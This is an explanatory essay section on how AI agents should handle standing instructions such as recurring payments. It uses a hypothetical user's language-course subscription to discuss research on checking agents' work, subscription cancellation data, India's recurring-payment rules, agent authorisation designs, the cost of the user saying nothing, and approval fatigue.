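Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use on tasks such as booking a trip and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Seven disliked having to check the work only at the end. When a result looked wrong, participants usually read the log from the start until they found the first bad step. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that step on.

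The researchers' model measures this routine in seconds. Each step has a probability of going right, and once one step fails, every later step counts as wrong. A check takes time, but it reduces the number of steps that the user must search and the agent must redo. The program works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. For a shopping task, the researchers assumed eight steps that each went right 87.5 percent of the time, so the agent would complete all eight without a mistake only about a third of the time.

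Forty-eight people from a university then supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played Overcooked. They did each kind of task once with a single check at the end and once with the model's checkpoints. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. Most of the saving came from tasks with an early mistake, which took about 29 percent less time. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task take 4.5 percent longer. Every run contained a mistake, so the average saving would be smaller in ordinary use, where some tasks go well.

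The experiment is about the agent's errors, not changes in what the user wants. Each participant had a fixed goal for a few minutes. In the model, a step also counts as settled once the user has verified it, but Rosa could approve a payment in March and no longer want it by June without the agent making any mistake.

Participants expected fewer checks on tasks they thought simple, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents often failed at them. Users might similarly resent being asked about a small monthly order, even if people often forget such orders.

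### When a bank replaces the card

Subscriptions are standing instructions that long predate AI agents, and they give better evidence about changed goals. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large payment card network to study ten popular American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. These subscriptions renew automatically, but when a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the subscription usually ends unless the subscriber gives the seller the new details.

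The services lost an average of 2 percent of their original subscribers in ordinary months, but 8 percent a month in the two months around a card replacement. This means about 12 percent of the original subscribers left during those two months who would otherwise probably have kept paying, at least for a while. Some might have moved the subscription to another card, but spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its old level on the new cards, so people had not generally stopped using those accounts.

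The people who left may have already stopped wanting the service. Commenting on the research in *Discussion*, Strulov-Shlain says that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers, and that how bad this is depends on why they don't cancel.

Einav and colleagues tried two explanations. In their inattention model, subscribers think about the subscription only in some months, but always do so when the card changes. Anyone who leaves at that point values the service at less than its price. The model fits the data when the average subscriber makes an active decision in only 18 percent of months, about once every five or six months. The figure ranged from under 5 percent for one service to 50 percent for another.

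In the other model, subscribers always pay attention, but cancelling or renewing takes effort. Suppose Rosa would give up 8 dollars to avoid doing either. In a normal month, she would keep the 40-dollar course unless it was worth less than 32 dollars to her. In the month her card changed, she would let it lapse unless it was worth more than 48. If she valued the lessons at 45 dollars, she would lose them even though she still thought them worth the price.

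Einav and colleagues cannot tell from the data how much each explanation contributes, but they think inattention probably matters more. A subscriber who leaves because the service is no longer worth its price may still have the goal that led them to subscribe, as Rosa would if she had found a free course. Some people also change their minds again. About 20 percent of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more, for any reason, resumed within the 25 months of the study.

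Letting a payment lapse when a card is replaced therefore suggests that the user has abandoned the goal, but doesn't prove it. If Rosa's card expired and she ignored the school's request for new details, her agent would have good reason to ask about the course, but not yet to withdraw her application to live in Japan.

### A reminder before every payment

The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026) sets binding rules, issued on 21 April 2026, for recurring payments by card, prepaid account or UPI, the country's instant payment system. The card issuer or other payment provider must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each debit, except for top-ups of road-toll tags and transport cards. The notice gives the merchant, amount and time, and the customer can opt out of that payment or the whole order. Every order must also have a validity period, which the customer can change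 at any time.

If the customer does nothing, a payment of up to 15,000 rupees goes through. A larger payment goes through only if the customer authenticates it again. The limit is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills, perhaps because missing one of these payments can do more harm than making it. Rosa's 40-dollar payments are well below either limit. Under these rules, she would have received a notice before each of the seven payments from June to December, and would have paid all 280 dollars unless she acted on a notice.

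The notice must include a reason for the debit, but under the rules, the customer's own order counts as the reason. Rosa's notice could therefore list her authorisation without mentioning that she gave it to learn Japanese. Opting out requires authentication, which prevents a stranger from cancelling her insurance but makes stopping a small payment more work than letting it continue.

Another clause lets issuers carry existing orders over to a reissued card. This keeps customers from missing payments they want to make, but it also removes the accidental check that revealed so many unwanted subscriptions in the American data. The notices and validity periods give customers more regular occasions to reconsider. But customers may not read the notices the law requires, and those who get one before every small payment may soon stop looking.

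### Permission that outlasts its purpose

Software often checks an agent's permission with a token, a digital credential that gives access to an account within set limits and usually until a set time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how systems grant and check such access. It calls it "authorization decay" when valid permission becomes stale, excessive or unclear as the work goes on, for example because the agent has finished the task or the user has changed the instructions.

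An expiry date on the token solves only part of this problem. The token may still work after the task is complete. It may also expire during the task, and the user then has to approve access again without a reminder of what it was for. A payment token valid until December shows that Rosa granted access in January, but not that she still has any use for the lessons.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that a system track the token's lifetime, how long the task is supposed to last, when the user approved it, how many times the agent has acted, and whether anyone has revoked the permission. A developer could then have the agent ask before making a seventh payment on a single approval. But the developer still couldn't use this record to tell Rosa from a keen learner who signed up on the same day.

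Version numbers have the same limitation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each change in an agent's authority produces a new number, and a checkpoint rejects any request that carries an old one. This would stop an agent from acting on permission that Rosa had since narrowed. But an unchanged number doesn't establish that a particular approval, or a condition behind it, is still valid, so the design allows for separate checks on these. A developer could allow the renewals only if Rosa had confirmed their purpose within the past six months. The July payment would then need a new approval even though nobody had edited her order.

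An agent also needs a way to respond when a check fails. Ordinary access systems only allow or deny a request, which is a poor fit when the doubt is whether someone still has a goal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds six other responses: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the permission, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back. Rosa's agent could defer the July payment until the last day the school would accept it, giving her more time to answer. It could also finish her residence application but narrow its own permission so that it could not pay a deposit.

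### A long order and short permissions

A standing instruction has to last for months, but the agent needs access to the user's money only for a few minutes at a time. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a design called AgentBound that separates the instruction from the access. The user signs a long-lived order that names the agent and sets its schedule, the limits on what it may do, and a hard end date. This order alone does not let the agent spend anything. Before each run, the system uses the order to create a short-lived permission for that run only.

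The system also fetches the latest version of the user's rules before it issues each permission. If Rosa had added a rule in May against spending more than 30 dollars on any course, it would apply to the June payment, and she would not have to find and edit the January order. Each rule can allow an action, forbid it or send it for review, and the most restrictive result applies. Rosa could also ask the system to send a renewal for review whenever she had opened no lessons for a month.

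If Rosa changes nothing, the system fetches the same rules in July as in January and issues another permission. Fresh permissions for each run reduce the damage a thief could do with a stolen token, and fresh rules pick up any change she has recorded, but neither shows that she has lost interest. The end date is the useful part for her. If the order had expired on 30 June, she would have wasted 40 dollars on the June lessons instead of 280 dollars by December. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published any experimental results for AgentBound, so the case for using it against stale instructions rests on reasoning like this.

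Payment standards have begun to include end dates too. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases an agent makes when the user is not there to approve them. The user signs a mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy. The standard recommends, but does not require, the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to complete its task. Merchants and payment companies must verify the mandate with conventional code, not a language model, so the limits don't depend on the agent remembering them.

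That recommendation works well for a purchase with a natural deadline. Someone who wants discounted headphones as a Christmas present can let the mandate expire on Christmas Eve. The application for Rosa's residence programme also has a deadline. But her course could go on for years, so "long enough to complete the task" doesn't settle the expiry date, and somebody has to choose one on another basis. The end of a school term would be sensible, because Rosa might reconsider then anyway.

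Other orders have no sensible end date. OpenAI gives the example of a reminder for a mother's birthday, with the repeat setting at "Never end". That setting is reasonable because few people stop wanting to remember their mother's birthday, and an unwanted reminder does little harm. With the same setting, an order for a paid subscription lasts until the user thinks to cancel it.

### Who pays when the user says nothing

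The arrangements described so far follow four designs. An agent can follow a standing instruction until the user cancels it, remind the user and continue, ask whether to continue and wait for an answer, or let the instruction expire unless the user renews it. These designs differ mainly in what happens when the user doesn't reply.

Suppose 1,000 people have an order like Rosa's. The lessons cost 40 dollars a month and are worth 60 to anyone who still wants them. Each message takes 2 dollars' worth of the recipient's attention. As in the earlier example, 70 percent of those who have given up ignore it, and so do half of those who still want the lessons. Nobody cancels without a prompt. The table shows the total loss in the month the message goes out if 300 of the 1,000 people have given up and if 50 have.

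| Design | If the user says nothing | Who bears the cost of silence | Loss if 300 have given up | Loss if 50 have given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run until cancelled | The agent pays | Everyone who has given up | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Remind and continue | The agent pays after a notice | Those who have given up and miss the notice | $10,400 | $3,400 |
| Ask and wait | The agent holds the payment | Those who still want the lessons and miss the question | $9,000 | $11,500 |
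| Expire unless renewed | The order ends | The same people, who must also set up the order again | $9,000 plus the trouble of starting again | $11,500 plus the trouble of starting again |

Stopping an order when the user doesn't reply is the better choice if many people have given up the goal behind it. If few have, stopping hurts far more people than it helps, and even a reminder takes up attention worth more than the money it saves. An order that expires twice a year causes the losses in the last row only in those two months, and in the other ten it behaves like an order that runs until cancelled.

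The table probably overstates the harm of stopping a language course. A keen learner who is locked out can renew the same day, whereas someone who has given up may not notice a 40-dollar payment for months. If those who still wanted the lessons lost only a quarter of the month's benefit before renewing, waiting for an answer would cost 3,750 dollars when 300 people had given up and 4,375 when 50 had. Insurance is the opposite case, because people don't use it from day to day and may discover that it has lapsed only when they need to make a claim.

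An expired instruction can also harm people other than the user. If a husband's payments for his wife's care stop because he missed a message, she suffers. A block on gambling sites should not end because the gambler ignored a question. For instructions like these, it is safer to send a reminder and leave the instruction in force even if the user doesn't reply.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a user's right to have an agent operate her accounts as revocable, because she must be able to end its access. But a user can also authorise an order for a limited time, so those who hold that an instruction stands until the user withdraws it need not prefer the first design. If Rosa agreed to an end date in January, the date is part of what she authorised, and an agent that stops on that date is following her instruction. An end date that the provider adds later without telling her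 is harder to defend on this view.

Subscriptions that run until cancelled also burden some customers more than others. Einav and colleagues treat taking a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow, as a sign of low financial sophistication. Cardholders who had taken one saw their subscriptions drop more sharply when their cards changed. If these customers are also less likely to read reminders, reminders might not help them much, which is a reason to consider an end date for payments that cost a lot and do little harm when they stop.

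### Approval fatigue

A question that makes sense for one standing instruction can become a nuisance when a user has many. Asking monthly about each of fifteen active tasks would produce 180 questions a year, and fifty tasks would produce 600. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to approve mechanically or to grant broad permission to stop them. Either response would defeat the purpose of asking. Rosa might tap "always allow" in March to dismiss a message about her news summary, and so authorise another year of Japanese lessons.

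In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on checking agents' work, 77 percent of participants disagreed that the extra checks disrupted them, which is somewhat reassuring. But they took part in a single session of about 15 minutes, had nothing to do but supervise an agent, and knew it might make mistakes. Their answers are weak evidence of how someone would treat the fortieth message in a year about orders that are nearly always fine.

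Surapani and colleagues recommend reserving approval requests for meaningful decisions and showing the user exactly what the agent will do, with options to approve once, change the details or refuse. For a standing instruction, the request should also state its purpose. For example, the agent could ask Rosa, "You asked in January for monthly lessons so that you could learn Japanese. Do you want to pay 40 dollars for July?" Unlike "Allow this payment?", this reminds her why she set up the lessons, so she can consider whether she still wants them.

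An agent could also ask about several orders in one message every few months. This would reduce interruptions, but people may approve everything on a list of fifteen items if there is a single button at the bottom. It would be better to list only the orders where a mistake would be costly or harmful. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should use the default that suits each order, for example letting the course lapse but continuing to pay the rent.

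### The commercial value of silence

Providers have a financial reason to prefer some designs to others. Einav and colleagues estimate that obstacles to cancelling, whether inattention or effort, roughly double sellers' revenue on average, assuming the same people would sign up either way. For one service, they calculate that the typical subscriber stayed for 14.2 months but would have left after 3.9 if fully attentive. For another, they estimate that inattention added only 14 percent to revenue.

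A simulated rule requiring subscribers to choose every six months whether to continue removed 45 percent of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48 percent in the model based on effort. Sellers that depend on this revenue, and companies whose agents earn a commission on each renewal, have little reason to adopt such a rule voluntarily.

Not every provider gains from a standing instruction that runs indefinitely. A company that charges a flat monthly fee for its agent pays for computing each time a scheduled task runs, so it might prefer to let an unread news summary expire. Other companies make money by finding and cancelling their customers' unwanted subscriptions, and an agent could do the same work. But a company paid for each cancellation would have an incentive to decide too quickly that Rosa had lost interest.

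Einav and colleagues suggest that a rule for digital services could require active renewal only when an account has been dormant for some time, so regular users would never be asked to renew. Rosa's school could apply this rule using its log of opened lessons. Nobody has tested the idea on Einav and colleagues' data, because card records don't show whether people use what they pay for.

Sellers might also gain from end dates. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment with a European newspaper, in which Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain found that people were less likely to sign up when the subscription renewed automatically than when it ended by itself. Some customers evidently stay away because they expect to forget to cancel. A few of them might give an agent a standing instruction only if they knew it would stop on its own.
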